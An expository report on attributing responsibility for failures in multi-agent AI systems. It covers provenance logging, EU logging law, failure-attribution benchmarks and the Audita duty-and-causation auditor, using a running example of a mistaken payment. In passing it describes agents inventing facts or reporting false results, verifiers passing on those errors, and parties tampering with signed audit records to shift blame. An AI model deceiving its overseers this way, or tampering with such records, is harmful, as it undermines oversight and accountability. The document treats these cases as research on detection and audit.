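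Good records need not slow an agent down much. Nian and colleagues report that Aegis, a program that checks and records each tool call before it runs, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. Aegis's records reach level 3. However, they include the agent that made the call but not the full chain of delegation, which is also missing from the example.

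They also tested a way to identify which agent wrote what when logs are missing, by hiding statistical signals in each agent's choice of words. With four to six agents, the method correctly attributed 82% to 87% of tokens, the short pieces of text that models produce. In a harder test that removed all agent identifiers, it scored only 21.5% to 24.5% at attributing text to agents, though other methods scored at most about 4%. Members of the same team developed both tools, and the paper acknowledges that independent tests would strengthen the evidence.

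### From a record to a share of responsibility

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, argue that nobody can compute responsibility for what AI agents do without provenance, a record of how an outcome came about. They want this record to let people measure each party's contribution, trace it to evidence, and step in before the harm becomes irreversible. They define a party's contribution to a harm as:

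κ = Pr(harm, given what happened) − Pr(harm, if the party's decisions are removed or neutralised)

Each party that could reasonably have foreseen the harm gets a share of responsibility in proportion to κ, and the others get none. Any remainder goes to an "institutional layer" of bodies that could have closed the gap through standards, monitoring or compensation.

In the payment case, κ is 0 for every reviewer, as under the but-for test, so all responsibility falls to institutions. A better record couldn't close this gap, because the test itself creates it. Mu and Najib's method would leave no gap with the same record. Provenance seems necessary for most of these calculations, but somebody still has to choose which definition to use.

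In preliminary experiments, Hu and colleagues converted logs from four sets of test tasks into a standard list of steps, then trained monitors to follow each run and predict whether it would soon fail. The monitors did much better than random scoring and a language model not trained for the task. In the web-browsing tasks, warning signs included a badly chosen search (risk score 0.51), which appeared on average a quarter of the way through a run, and leaving for an outside search engine (0.43).

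Such warnings could help someone stop an agent in time, but they don't show who caused the failure. Hu and colleagues trace the bad search to the developer of the agent's add-on skill and the outside search to the platform operator, but these are their own interpretations, not outputs of the monitor. A step can also predict failure without causing it. In the customer-service tasks, one warning sign was telling a customer that insurance was not allowed, which may have been correct.

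### Liability firebreaks

Under ordinary contracts, a claim for a loss passes down the chain one link at a time. Firm A would claim against the helper's company, which would then claim against the outside service. In a long chain, the person who gave the original instruction can't reasonably be expected to check every later party. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose "liability firebreaks", points set in advance by contract at which an agent must do one of two things:

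- accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain
- stop and ask the human who gave the task for updated authority.

Suppose there is a firebreak just before the helper calls the outside service. The helper must either commit its company to cover the service's mistakes or ask firm A's manager for permission. If the helper's company accepts liability, firm A has only one company to pursue. If the helper asks, the manager at least learns that an outside service will read the invoice, and the record shows whether she agreed.

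An AI agent has no money, so its acceptance of liability is useful only if it has authority to bind a company that can pay. Tomašev and colleagues want stricter firebreaks for actions that nobody can undo, such as sending money. They also warn that people who receive too many approval requests start granting them without thinking. A manager who does this could become another moral crumple zone, because her name would be on every approval.

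The firebreak is still an untested proposal, and it solves only part of the payment case. It covers what happens downstream of one party, but the loss also required an approval from at least one other firm. The helper's agreement doesn't determine how firms A, B and C should share the loss.

### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act will make some logging compulsory. In the official text, the European Commission's *Article 12*, high-risk AI systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The article's second paragraph, which appears in Mishcon's *Article 12 Record-keeping*, requires systems to be able to record events relevant to:

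- identifying risks and substantial modifications
- monitoring the system after it goes on the market
- monitoring by the organisation that uses it.

For most systems, the article doesn't specify which fields to log. Its third paragraph, which *Article 12 Record Keeping* reproduces, sets a minimum list of fields for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must record the times of use, the database, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

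None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July 2026, amended the Act. Under the new timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the logging duty starts on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring. It starts on 2 August 2028 for systems under Annex I, which covers products such as machinery and medical devices. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, also shows the Act taking full effect in 2028.

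An agent that checks payment orders probably falls outside both groups, so firm A might never have this duty. Even a system that complies may not record the facts an investigator needs. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that typical logs of inputs, outputs and errors are not enough for high-risk work that people and AI share, because many serious failures come from breakdowns in delegation and oversight.

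### What records can't capture

A complete record of messages still misses influence that doesn't pass through messages. Reid and colleagues found that organisations rarely connect their agents deliberately, but that agents working for different people may interact through shared documents, calendars and code. Suppose the helper wrongly writes in a shared supplier file that the bank details are correct, and firm B's agent reads the note before it approves. The two agents exchanged no messages, so their votes look independent although both are based on the same mistake. Logging every read and write would reveal the connection, but a phone call to firm C's officer might still go unrecorded.

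Fuller records may also conflict with data-protection rules that limit how much personal data an organisation collects, and the helper's company may not want firm A to know which supplier it uses. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that the helper's company could check the service itself and send firm A a signed summary. Another option is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a program ran correctly without revealing its data. Neither would necessarily have exposed this error. If the helper's program is written to treat an empty result as "no mismatch", the proof would show only that the program ran as written.

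Such proofs also take more time and computing power than signatures. Tomašev and colleagues worry that safety could become a luxury, and propose mandatory minimum checks for tasks such as financial transactions. Hu and colleagues answer the objection about cost by arguing that a lack of trust holds back the use of AI agents more than the cost of keeping records does. That argument may persuade a large bank, but a small firm would still have to pay for the records.

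The hardest fact to recover is what an agent would otherwise have done. To find out, an investigator has to run it again with something changed. If the developer offers the model only as an online service, she may be unable to reproduce the random choices behind its original output, and the developer may since have altered or withdrawn the model. With the exact input, model version and settings, she can at least repeat the run many times. If firm A's agent approves the order in 70 of 100 repeats, the 95% confidence interval for its approval rate is about 61% to 79%. This estimates how the model usually behaves, but it can't establish what that copy of the agent would have done on that occasion.

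## Finding which AI agent caused a failure

A team of AI agents may take more than a hundred steps over one task, so even a complete log takes time to read. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes how a made-up fact or a wrong tool call can spread from agent to agent until the original mistake is hard to find. Engineers use the term "failure attribution" for identifying, from the record of a failed task, which AI agent caused the failure and at which step. Researchers have been trying to automate this since 2025.

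### The earliest step that would have saved the run

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced the problem along with a set of test cases called Who&When. The aim is to find the "decisive error", which Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, define with a formula. In simpler notation:

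D(i) = 1 if correcting step i would have turned failure into success, and 0 otherwise

decisive step = the smallest i for which D(i) = 1

responsible agent = the agent that acted at the decisive step

We compute D(i) by keeping everything before step i, replacing the action at step i with a correct one and letting the agents continue from there, as *ReCast* (2026) describes. The agents' later choices are partly random, so the same correction may prevent the failure in one rerun but not in another. D(i) is therefore a probability, although the definition treats it as a yes or a no.

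*DeFA* (2026) gives a short example from Who&When, in which agents had to compare film rankings and gave the wrong count.

| Step | What happened | Would correcting it have saved the run? |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | WebSurfer, an agent that browses the web, retrieved a table of rankings | No, assuming the table was right |
| 16 | Another agent, Assistant, used the table to compare two rankings and made a mistake | Yes |
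| 19 | The system output the resulting count | Yes, but step 16 came first |

The decisive step is 16, and Assistant is the responsible agent.

This definition applies the but-for test to each step and selects the earliest step that passes. It therefore has the same weakness as the but-for test. In the payment case, D is 0 for every vote, so the definition identifies nobody.

If no single correction would be enough to prevent a failure, *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) chooses the step whose correction would reduce the failure most. In one example, three agents called WebSurfer, Orchestrator and Assistant had to find the missing character in a program written in the language Unlambda. They answered "k", but the correct answer was a backtick. WebSurfer returned incomplete definitions at step 8, and Orchestrator passed them on at step 9 without checking them. At step 12, Assistant invented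 a solution based on them. Wang and colleagues judge that correcting step 8 or step 9 would have helped but not fully solved the problem, so they choose step 12.

Their score for each step depends on the order of the log. They correct the steps in order from the first, and each step's score is the improvement that its correction adds to the earlier ones. If we scored the reviewers this way in the order A, B, C, correcting firm A's vote would change nothing, and then correcting firm B's vote would stop the payment. Firm B's agent would get all the responsibility just because it came second, which the Shapley value would avoid.

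### Ways to search the log

The Who&When dataset contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems. The 126 short runs average about nine steps, and some of the 58 longer runs have over 100. Experts agreed on the responsible agent and the decisive step for each run. According to the project page for *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, the best accuracy in 2025 was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step. Liao and colleagues' figures for random guessing average about 24% for the agent and 14% for the step, so the best method was no better than chance at finding the step.

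The simplest method is to give a language model the log and ask it where the mistake is. The model can read the whole log at once, judge one step at a time, or repeatedly choose which half of the remaining log contains the mistake. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models do this much better. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra found the step with the mistake in 52.4% of short runs, and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 found it in 39.3% of long ones. However, the published percentages are consistent with a test on only 63 short runs and 28 long ones. If the test was that small, the result for long runs represents 11 correct answers, with a 95% confidence interval of about 24% to 58%.

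Another method is to train a model specifically for attribution. This requires many failed runs with known causes. *AgenTracer* built a collection of these, called TracerTraj, by replaying runs with changes and by planting faults. *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to judge each step using the steps around it and the same agent's other actions. On 790 TracerTraj runs held out from training, the model found the right agent in 81.0% and the right step in 63.3%. On Who&When, without further training, these figures fell to 45.7% and 20.1%, so the model seems to have learned a good deal about its training data that does not apply elsewhere. Its predictions were still useful as hints to another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose step accuracy rose from 22.3% to 43.5% when they were added to the log.

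Zheng and colleagues also found that a model's answer may not reflect all the information inside it. When they asked Qwen 7B, a small open model, directly, it found the right step in at most 14.3% of short runs. A simple classifier that read the model's internal activations did so in 47.6%, but they had trained it on other runs from the same benchmark, so it may partly have learned where these systems usually fail.

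A dependency graph shows which steps used information from which earlier steps. Liao and colleagues have a language model build one from the log and trace it back from the wrong answer. The model marks where an error entered, where later steps passed it on and where an agent corrected it. A separate search looks for loops in which agents keep repeating an approach that isn't working. These searches produce at most four candidates, and the model judges which one, if repaired, would have made the run succeed. Using GPT-4o, an older model, this method found the right step in 50.0% of short runs and 32.8% of long ones, compared with 15.9% and 5.2% for reading the whole log at once. On long runs, it beat the previous best method by 3.45 percentage points, or two runs out of 58.

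The remaining method is to replay the run with one step changed. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* on TraceElephant, their benchmark of 220 failed runs from three systems. An AI agent first examines the log and suggests up to three suspect steps, with the output it would have expected from each. The system then reruns the task up to a suspect step, changes the request to avoid the suspected error and observes the next three steps. Replay raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3% but hardly affected agent accuracy. In these tests, the method also had the task's correct answer or test results, and without them step accuracy with replay was 27.6%.

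Chen and colleagues stop the replay after three steps because many failures come from the design of the system, so correcting one step may not save the whole run. But the definition depends on whether the whole run would have succeeded, so even this replay doesn't test it directly. Liao and colleagues ask a model to imagine the repair instead of replaying the run. This is consistent with how experts labelled Who&When. Accuracy on these benchmarks therefore measures agreement with people's judgments about what would have happened.

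*Who&When Pro* reduces this problem by creating failures on purpose. The researchers exactly replayed the beginning of successful runs and then inserted a fault in each, producing 12,326 failed runs. They therefore know where each fault is, but planted faults may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

| Method | Test data | Model | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best method in 2025 | Who&When | Various | 53.5% | 14.2% |
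| Reading the log (Zheng and colleagues) | Who&When, short runs | GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% |
| Reading the log (Zheng and colleagues) | Who&When, long runs | Opus 4.8 | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Dependency graph (Liao and colleagues) | Who&When, short runs | GPT-4o | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Dependency graph (Liao and colleagues) | Who&When, long runs | GPT-4o | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Trained attributor (Jiang and colleagues) | TracerTraj | ASCon | 81.0% | 63.3% |
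| Trained attributor as a hint (Jiang and colleagues) | Who&When | DeepSeek-V4-Pro with ASCon | 67.4% | 43.5% |
| Replay (Chen and colleagues) | TraceElephant | GPT-4o | 66.7% | 33.3% |

Early mistakes can be especially hard to find, perhaps because a bad plan can look reasonable until the agents have followed it for a while. In Magentic-One, a system in which an orchestrator directs a fixed team of agents, Chen and colleagues' method found the decisive step in 52% of runs when it was in the last third, but in only 8% when it was in the first third, even though the system's failures were concentrated in the early steps.

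Very different methods get similar results on the combined short and long runs of Who&When. Step accuracy is about 45% for Liao and colleagues' graph, 43.5% for DeepSeek with ASCon's hints and 47% for GPT-5.6 Terra reading the log. Part of the remaining error may come from the benchmark's labels, which depend on some debatable choices.

### When a checker misses the error

Suppose one agent invents a fact at step 5 and a verifier agent approves it at step 7. Under Who&When's definition, the first agent is responsible if correcting step 5 would have made the run succeed. Under TraceElephant's rule, the verifier is responsible, because the run was still recoverable until the verifier failed to catch the invented fact.

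Chen and colleagues formally define the decisive step as the earliest one after which every feasible continuation fails. This is close to the idea that a party is responsible for removing the last chance of a safe ending. Their formula counts any feasible rescue, including a lucky correction by an agent that had no duty to check. Their explanation of it differs slightly, because it counts only a rescue that was explicitly some agent's job, and this adds a duty to what looks like a purely causal test.

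Liao and colleagues' method usually treats an agent that only passes on an error as a "carrier", which is not responsible. It makes an exception if the agent adds a new error or makes an important decision about what the system does next. A verifier that approves another agent's error could count as either a carrier or a responsible agent.

Other benchmarks allow more than one answer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces MP-Bench, in which experts can mark as many steps as they like. Aegis-Bench, which Jiang and colleagues also used, can list several faulty agents and several kinds of error for one run.

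| Benchmark | Runs | Responsible agent when a checker misses another agent's error |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When | 184 | The agent that made the error, if correcting it would have saved the run |
| TraceElephant | 220 | The checker, if catching such errors was explicitly its job |
| MP-Bench | 289 | Either or both, depending on the expert |
| Aegis-Bench | Over 9,000 | One or several agents |
| Who&When Pro | 12,326 | Presumably the agent with the planted fault |

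The choice of rule can shift responsibility from one company's agent to another's. In the earlier delegation example, an outside service returned an empty result, the helper reported "no mismatch" and firm A's agent approved the order. Suppose firm A's approval alone had released the money. If we consider only the AI agents' actions, Who&When's definition selects the helper, because an accurate report would have prevented the loss. TraceElephant's rule selects firm A's agent if firm A had told that agent to check the helper's work, and the helper otherwise. Anyone who presents such a result as evidence should state which rule produced it.

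### When experts disagree

In and colleagues tested whether there is usually one right answer. Three specialists with five to more than ten years' experience in AI independently examined 289 logs. They marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure, explained why and described what the agent should have done. Each specialist spent about 31 minutes on a long run.

| Specialists who marked the step | Share of all marked steps |
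|---|---|
| All three | 16.2% |
| Two | 27.8% |
| One | 56.1% |

Analysts sometimes disagreed about strategy. In one example, one analyst thought the agents should have searched the web first, while another thought it was acceptable to start by writing code. They therefore disagreed about which step began the failure. Neither was obviously wrong, because more than one approach could have completed the task.

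The figures probably overstate how often experts would disagree about the decisive step, since the specialists could mark any number of steps, including minor ones. They also didn't discuss their answers, so some differences may be oversights. Chen and colleagues asked three annotators to name only one agent and one step per run. Before discussion, the annotators' agreement was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They later agreed on every label, but more than one answer may still have been reasonable.

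In and colleagues argue that language models did badly on earlier benchmarks mainly because those benchmarks accepted only one answer. They asked each model to analyse a log three times, ranked the steps by how often the model chose them, and compared this ranking with the experts'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 out of 1 on long runs and 0.79 on short runs, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for a random ranking. Combining models from different companies usually gave better results than asking one model repeatedly.

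These scores show that models can identify many of the steps experts find suspicious. But matching a ranking is a different task from finding the earliest step whose correction would have prevented the failure, so the scores don't show that earlier benchmarks were the main problem. A score of 0.44 also leaves plenty of room for improvement.

The evidence against a single root cause is stronger. The experts often disagreed, Wang and colleagues found a run in which several errors contributed, and Chen and colleagues observed that correcting one step may not rescue a badly designed system. In such cases, choosing one step is a convention that gives engineers somewhere to start. A report would often be more accurate if it listed several candidate steps and the reason for suspecting each.

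### A step to repair, not a party to blame

A wrong answer wastes some of an engineer's time, and a roughly right one may still lead to the fault. A wrong answer is more serious if a company has to pay because of it. Liao and colleagues' method chooses the wrong agent in about 31% of the Who&When runs. Wang and colleagues describe their method as a diagnostic tool to support human analysis, not an automated way to decide who is accountable.

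Even a perfect method for finding the decisive step would not settle whether anyone was legally at fault. Suppose the outside service had misread a smudged digit that no available software could read correctly, and the helper and firm A's agent had both relied on its answer. The misreading might still be the decisive step, since a correct reading would have saved the money. Adding a check there would be sensible even if nobody had been careless. In the original payment case, no single approval is decisive, even though all three reviewers could have been careless.

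Knowing what kind of error occurred would help assign blame, because an agent that ignored an instruction is usually more to blame than one that never received it. In *VerifyMAS*, Qiao, Tong and colleagues (2026) try to identify the error by testing possible errors against the whole log. For example, a language model judges whether the log supports the claim that "an agent deviated from the specified task requirements", contradicts it or leaves it uncertain. The model looks for the responsible agents only if the log supports the claim.

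Identifying the faulty agent and its error together is difficult. With GPT-4.1, the method had an F1 score of 49.5 out of 100 on Aegis-Bench for identifying faulty agents, but only 7.6 for matching the right agent with the right kind of error. F1 penalises both missed errors and false accusations. Jiang and colleagues' trained model reached 31.8 on the matching task. Even a correct label such as "deviated from the task" would not show whether the agent had a good reason to deviate, or whether the deviation breached a duty of the kind that Audita checks.

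The search also leaves out many of the people and companies that might have to answer for a loss. *ReCast*, for example, considers only the actions of AI models. If a manager at firm A had told the firm's agent to approve small orders without opening the invoice, the agent's approval might appear in the log as the decisive step. *ReCast* would not consider the manager's instruction, even though changing it would prevent the same error in every later order.

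## Judging conduct against registered duties

Failure attribution can identify the step that caused a failure without showing whether anyone did wrong there. To find that out, an investigator has to compare what a party did with what it was supposed to do. If firm B had promised that its agent would check the bank details on every payment order, approving an order without checking them broke that promise, whatever the agent predicted the other reviewers would do.

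### Who owes an account to whom

*Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a review of 217 articles on non-governmental organisations that found 113 different conceptions of accountability. Most of the definitions the paper surveys, including Bovens's, describe a relation between two parties. The process usually has three phases. The party that owes the account provides information, the two parties debate it, and the other party reaches a judgment. The judgment may require the first party to correct the error, pay compensation or change its procedures.

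In *Accountability as a Foundation for Requirements in Sociotechnical Systems*, Chopra and Singh base the right to ask for an explanation on legitimate expectations. For example, a patient who expects a hospital to keep her records private can demand an explanation if they leak. In their formal version, each expectation specifies the two parties, a condition that triggers it and a result that should or should not follow. Commitments and prohibitions are both kinds of expectation.

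Chopra and Singh distinguish accountability from traceability and punishment, which computer scientists often confuse with it. A perfect log is of little use if nobody has the right to ask about its contents. Accountability also need not lead to punishment. For example, a nurse who saves a life by giving a prohibited drug may have to explain why she gave it, and may then be rewarded.

Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness based on Accountability in Multiagent Organizations*, write the accountability relation as AA(x, y, r, u), which means that when r holds, y may ask x for an account of u. In the payment case, x could be firm B's agent, y the company making the payment, r the discovery that money has gone astray, and u the check of the bank details. x doesn't have to carry out u, but must be able to explain what happened. In their example of a yoghurt factory, a supervising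 agent fills no cups itself but can account for the filling because the filling machine must account to it. If firm B's agent passed its check to a helper, it would need a similar right to question the helper.

### A duty written as a rule

Chopra and Singh (2016), in *Custard*, present a language for writing expectations as rules that a program can check against a log. Firm B's duty might look like this:

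```
commitment CheckBankDetails firmB to payer
create     Engaged
detach     OrderReceived
discharge  DetailsCompared [OrderReceived, VoteCast]
```

The duty exists once the payer engages firm B. It becomes active for each order that firm B's agent receives, and the agent fulfils it by comparing the order with the invoice before voting. If the log shows an order and a vote with no comparison in between, the agent has violated the duty for that order. A comparison made the next day would not undo the violation. Without the deadline in the last line, the program could never find a violation, because the agent might still make the comparison later.

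An agent that compared the documents, noticed the mismatch and approved the order anyway would have complied with this rule. A second rule would have to prohibit approval after a mismatch. The first rule also doesn't require the comparison to produce a result, so an agent could comply by comparing the order with an unreadable scan.

Breaking a rule isn't always wrong, either. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, give the example of a driverless taxi that exceeds the speed limit because its passenger is having a medical emergency. They argue that for accountability, whoever enforces the rules needs to detect violations and also know the reasons for them. In their scheme, the enforcer waives the penalty for a justified exception. If someone openly breaks a rule to protest against it, the enforcer still imposes the penalty but records the protest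 as a sign that the rule may need changing. A program that checks only firm B's log would report the same violation whether the agent had been careless or had approved an urgent payment for medicine while the invoice system was down.

### How Audita reaches a verdict

A party can breach a duty without contributing to the harm. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) describes a program that combines duties with a causal test to investigate incidents involving people, AI agents and robots. Someone first defines the harmful outcome, such as a robot coming within half a metre of a person. The program then works backwards through a record of signed messages that cite one another. Each message states the effect its author intended.

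1. The program checks whether each command's intended effect occurred and helped to produce the outcome. Du and Chen call this the production gate. If a supervisor stops a robot before it obeys a dangerous command, and a later command causes a collision, the gate removes the first command from the list of possible causes.
2. The program grades the remaining commands using Halpern's 2015 definition of cause. If X is the set of commands that make up a cause and W is the set of variables frozen at their actual values, each party with a command in X gets a grade of 1/(|X| + |W|), where the bars mean the number of items in the set. If a party belongs to several causes, the program uses its highest grade.
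3. The program replays the incident with the commands in X changed. If the replay doesn't reduce the risk of harm by a margin chosen in advance, the program doesn't report the cause.
4. The program gives a verdict in four parts taken from the law of negligence: duty, breach, causation and harm. It finds a party culpable only if the party breached a duty and has a grade above 0.

If the investigator can't reproduce the original run exactly, the program has to compare many replays of the original incident with many of a changed version. At 95% confidence, Du and Chen's formula requires the observed risk to fall by about 30 percentage points more than the chosen margin with 100 replays of each version, or about 9 points more with 1,000 of each.

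### The verdict on the three reviewers

Suppose only firm B's agent had a duty to check bank details. Any two approvals form a cause with nothing frozen, so every reviewer still has a grade of 1/2.

| Reviewer | Duty to check? | Breach? | Causal grade | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A's agent | No | No | 1/2 | Involved, not culpable |
| Firm B's agent | Yes | Yes | 1/2 | Culpable |
| Firm C's officer | No | No | 1/2 | Involved, not culpable |

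This fills the gap left by the but-for test without dividing blame. Du and Chen intend the verdict to inform the judgment of courts and insurers, not replace it.

Firm B could correctly reply that its agent's objection would not have stopped the payment, since the other two reviewers would still have approved it. Du and Chen describe the causal part of the verdict as showing whether the breach made a difference, but their formula requires only that the party's action belong to a set of actions that together made a difference. This looser test is useful when several careless parties could otherwise each escape blame by pointing to the others. Here, though, the other two reviewers breached no duty, so firm B's agent is the only culpable party for a loss it could not have prevented alone.

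In the earlier dispute over the officer's unopened vote, the production gate would remove her approval because it had no effect. Firm C's lawyers would then no longer have to argue for an extra variable, but they might still have to argue about what counts as the effect of a vote.

### How well it worked

Du and Chen tested Audita on AI agents solving school mathematics problems. A planner divided the work, three solvers produced answers, an aggregator combined them under a stated rule, and a verifier checked the result. The researchers deliberately introduced some faults and collected 145 failures in three sets of runs. They also built CulpaBench, a benchmark of over 1,000 simulated robot accidents.

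A method's score for each failure is the sum of the differences between the grades it gave the parties and the correct grades, so a lower score is better.

| Method | Error on mathematics failures | Error on simulated accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Language model reading the whole log | 0.589 | 0.303 |
| Changing one step at a time | 0.408 | 0.433 |
| Shapley value | 0.223 | 0.452 |
| Audita without duties | 0.408 | 0.367 |
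| Audita, allowed to see the right answers to the problems | 0.170 | 0.000 |
| Audita, not allowed to see them | 0.159 | – |

The version in the last row is the one a company could use in practice, where nobody has an answer key. It did at least as well as the version with the key because that version counted a wrong answer as a breach even when the solver had followed its duties, while the benchmark did not.

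The figures in the table depend heavily on how Du and Chen defined the correct grades. They used Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, restricted to parties that had breached a duty, and Audita computes the same measure. In the payment case, the correct grades would be 0, 1/2 and 0. A language model that named firm B's agent as the only culprit would have an error of 0.5, even though it picked the right party. The Shapley value would give each reviewer 1/3 and have an error of 0.83, largely because it ignores duties.

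The perfect score on simulated accidents therefore shows that the program calculates what its designers intended, but it isn't evidence that the definition is right. The score is useful evidence against programming errors because Du and Chen wrote separate code to work out the correct causal grades by rerunning the simulated world without particular commands.

The comparison with the Shapley value is also closer than the headline result suggests. On the smallest model tested, the Shapley value had an error of 0.041 and Audita had an error of 0.111, but Audita did better on the two larger models.

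### Shared causes and accidents without a culprit

One result that depends less on the scoring is that nearly all the failures had joint causes: a solver's mistake and the aggregator's failure to deal with it. Du and Chen had expected few such cases, because they had usually introduced only one fault. They report that 95–98% of failures had joint causes, but their counts of 56 out of 57, 43 out of 47 and 39 out of 41 give 91–98%. The design of the team probably explains much of this, since the aggregator had a duty that, if met, would have prevented most failures. Many real teams also include a checker, however. In 58.7% of the failed runs in the Who&When benchmark, an agent whose role was to verify or direct the work stayed silent about the decisive error, and the benchmark blamed a different agent.

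The simulated accidents included 300 that no party had caused. Audita blamed nobody for these, but language models named a culprit every time, even though the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer. In another test, a robot struck a maintenance worker because a supervisor had never ordered it to stop. Every command issued complied with the rules. The language models blamed an innocent party in 67% to 100% of runs, unless the prompt listed the supervisor as a possible culprit.

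These errors are serious, and an investigator who simply asks a model "Who is to blame?" should know about them. But Du and Chen used old models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, and Zheng and colleagues found that newer ones read failure logs much better. Newer models might also be more willing to answer that nobody was to blame.

Audita's advantage disappears when it can't replay an incident. On Who&When, which contains only fixed logs, a reduced version found the right agent in 40.8% of runs, while language models using the same logs scored between 41.3% and 51.1%. The full method's running time also roughly doubled with each additional possible cause, from about 0.9 seconds with eight to 62 seconds with 14. At that rate, 30 possible causes would take about seven weeks.

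Nobody has yet tested Audita on physical robots or in a working business. Du and Chen based the simulated accidents on 42 public records of robot accidents, but none of those records involved several causes that were each sufficient for the harm. They took that structure from legal and philosophical writing. Cases like the payment one, where the loss would still have happened if any one reviewer had decided differently, may therefore be less common in factories than in the literature on responsibility.

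### What a dishonest party can still do

A company facing a large claim has a reason to tamper with the evidence. In Du and Chen's tests, forged messages had no effect when the program used signed records, because they failed the signature check. When the program used unsigned copies, the forged messages made an innocent party look responsible in all 450 tests.

Deleting a message is harder to prevent, so Audita reports a range of grades. Suppose someone deletes the officer's approval from the payment record. Firm A's agent has a grade of 1/2 if there were three approvals and 1 if there were only two. The program would report "1/2 to 1" and name the officer as the author of the missing message. Du and Chen prove that deleting evidence can't make a culpable party look clearly innocent. It can only make the result uncertain, and the result will note whose messages are missing.

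An insider with a valid key can, without altering the record, choose its own actions so that an innocent party's action becomes a true cause of the harm. No record-keeping system can prevent this, because the record is accurate. Du and Chen prove that a party whose own recorded conduct complied with its duties is never found culpable, whatever the others do. If the parties had registered in advance how their agents were meant to behave, the program can also identify which departures from that behaviour put the innocent party in this position. In all 600 simulated attacks, the victim's causal grade rose to 1, but the program never found the victim culpable.

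The proof is less impressive than it sounds, because culpability is defined to require a breach. Du and Chen acknowledge that the guarantee follows from how they built the system, and that they derived the attacks from their own theorems. The guarantee is still valuable to a company that wants to know in advance how to avoid being found culpable. But it assumes that nobody steals a key, and it is only as fair as the duties. It would not protect an agent given a duty it could not fulfil.

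Unrecorded influence is another problem. When the researchers moved 31% of the parties' coordination to unrecorded channels, an average of 0.157 of responsibility disappeared from the verdicts rather than shifting to anyone else.

### Honest mistakes

Suppose firm B's agent did compare the order with the invoice, but a smudge on the scan made two different account numbers look the same. The agent fulfilled its duty, but its wrong answer helped cause the loss. A standard therefore can't both clear every party that complied and find culpable every party whose wrong answer helped cause harm.

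Du and Chen prove that no standard can meet both requirements if it relies only on the record and if parties who comply can still make mistakes. The smudged invoice is enough to show this, because the two requirements contradict each other in that case. They add that catching every wrong answer would require knowing which answers were right, so the auditor would need to be able to do the original task. This limit applies equally to human auditors and programs.

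They choose to clear the honest agent, as the law of negligence generally would. As a result, when a loss is caused entirely by honest mistakes, several parties are involved but none is culpable. People have disagreed about whether to call such a case a responsibility gap or an accident since Matthias's example of a vehicle on Mars.

### Who writes the duties

In one experiment, Du and Chen changed only the standard of duty and kept the causal facts the same, which reversed 69.8% of the culpability findings. The rows below show how easily this can happen in the payment case. In every row, all three reviewers approve and each has a causal grade of 1/2.

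| Who had a registered duty to check? | Who is culpable? |
|---|---|
| Firm B's agent | Firm B's agent |
| Firm A's agent and the officer | Firm A's agent and the officer |
| All three reviewers | All three reviewers |
| Nobody | Nobody |

Du and Chen conclude that a verdict should always be given with the standard used to reach it. That seems right, but it also means that much of the argument about blame will take place when firms negotiate the contract, before any harm occurs. Each firm would prefer the duty to fall on another, and the one with the best lawyers may get its way.

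The last row of the table shows the original gap again. Three reviewers approved a visible error, and the program clears them all because nobody registered a duty to check. A missing duty is even more damaging when the harm results from inaction. Audita includes an omission in its causal model only if a registered duty required the missing action, so without that duty, a manager who failed to switch off a faulty agent would not appear as a cause.

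Missing duties are common in ordinary organisations. Chopra and Singh discuss a study of a 501-bed hospital where ward staff complained that patients arrived from the emergency department poorly looked after, often with incomplete laboratory tests. The department's charge nurse didn't think the department was responsible for how well kept the patients were. Chopra and Singh would give the department an explicit commitment to the patient. They would also let staff decline work beyond their capacity, because overwork is a legitimate reason for falling short. Firm C's officer would need a similar right if she had hundreds of orders to check each day.

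A designer can look for some missing duties in advance. Baldoni and colleagues define a "responsibility coverage" test, which a process passes if somebody is in charge of every basic step. If the payment process lists "compare the bank details" as a step but assigns it to nobody, the process fails and the designer can fix it. But the process still passes if the designer forgot to list the step. Slavkovik and colleagues argue that rules can cover every situation only in small, controlled environments, so some duties will always be missing from a process that deals with the outside world.

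Courts often fill such gaps by asking what a reasonable person would have done. Du and Chen allow for this by judging breaches against a "reasonable-agent" standard as well as the written specification. But their guarantees hold only if a program can apply that standard to the record, so someone still has to decide beforehand what a reasonable reviewer would check.

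## Turning responsibility into liability

Even if a court found all three reviewers' firms at fault for the bad payment, the company that lost the $900,000 would not know how much it could recover. That depends on liability, which the law connects to blame only loosely.

### Paying without blame, and blame without paying

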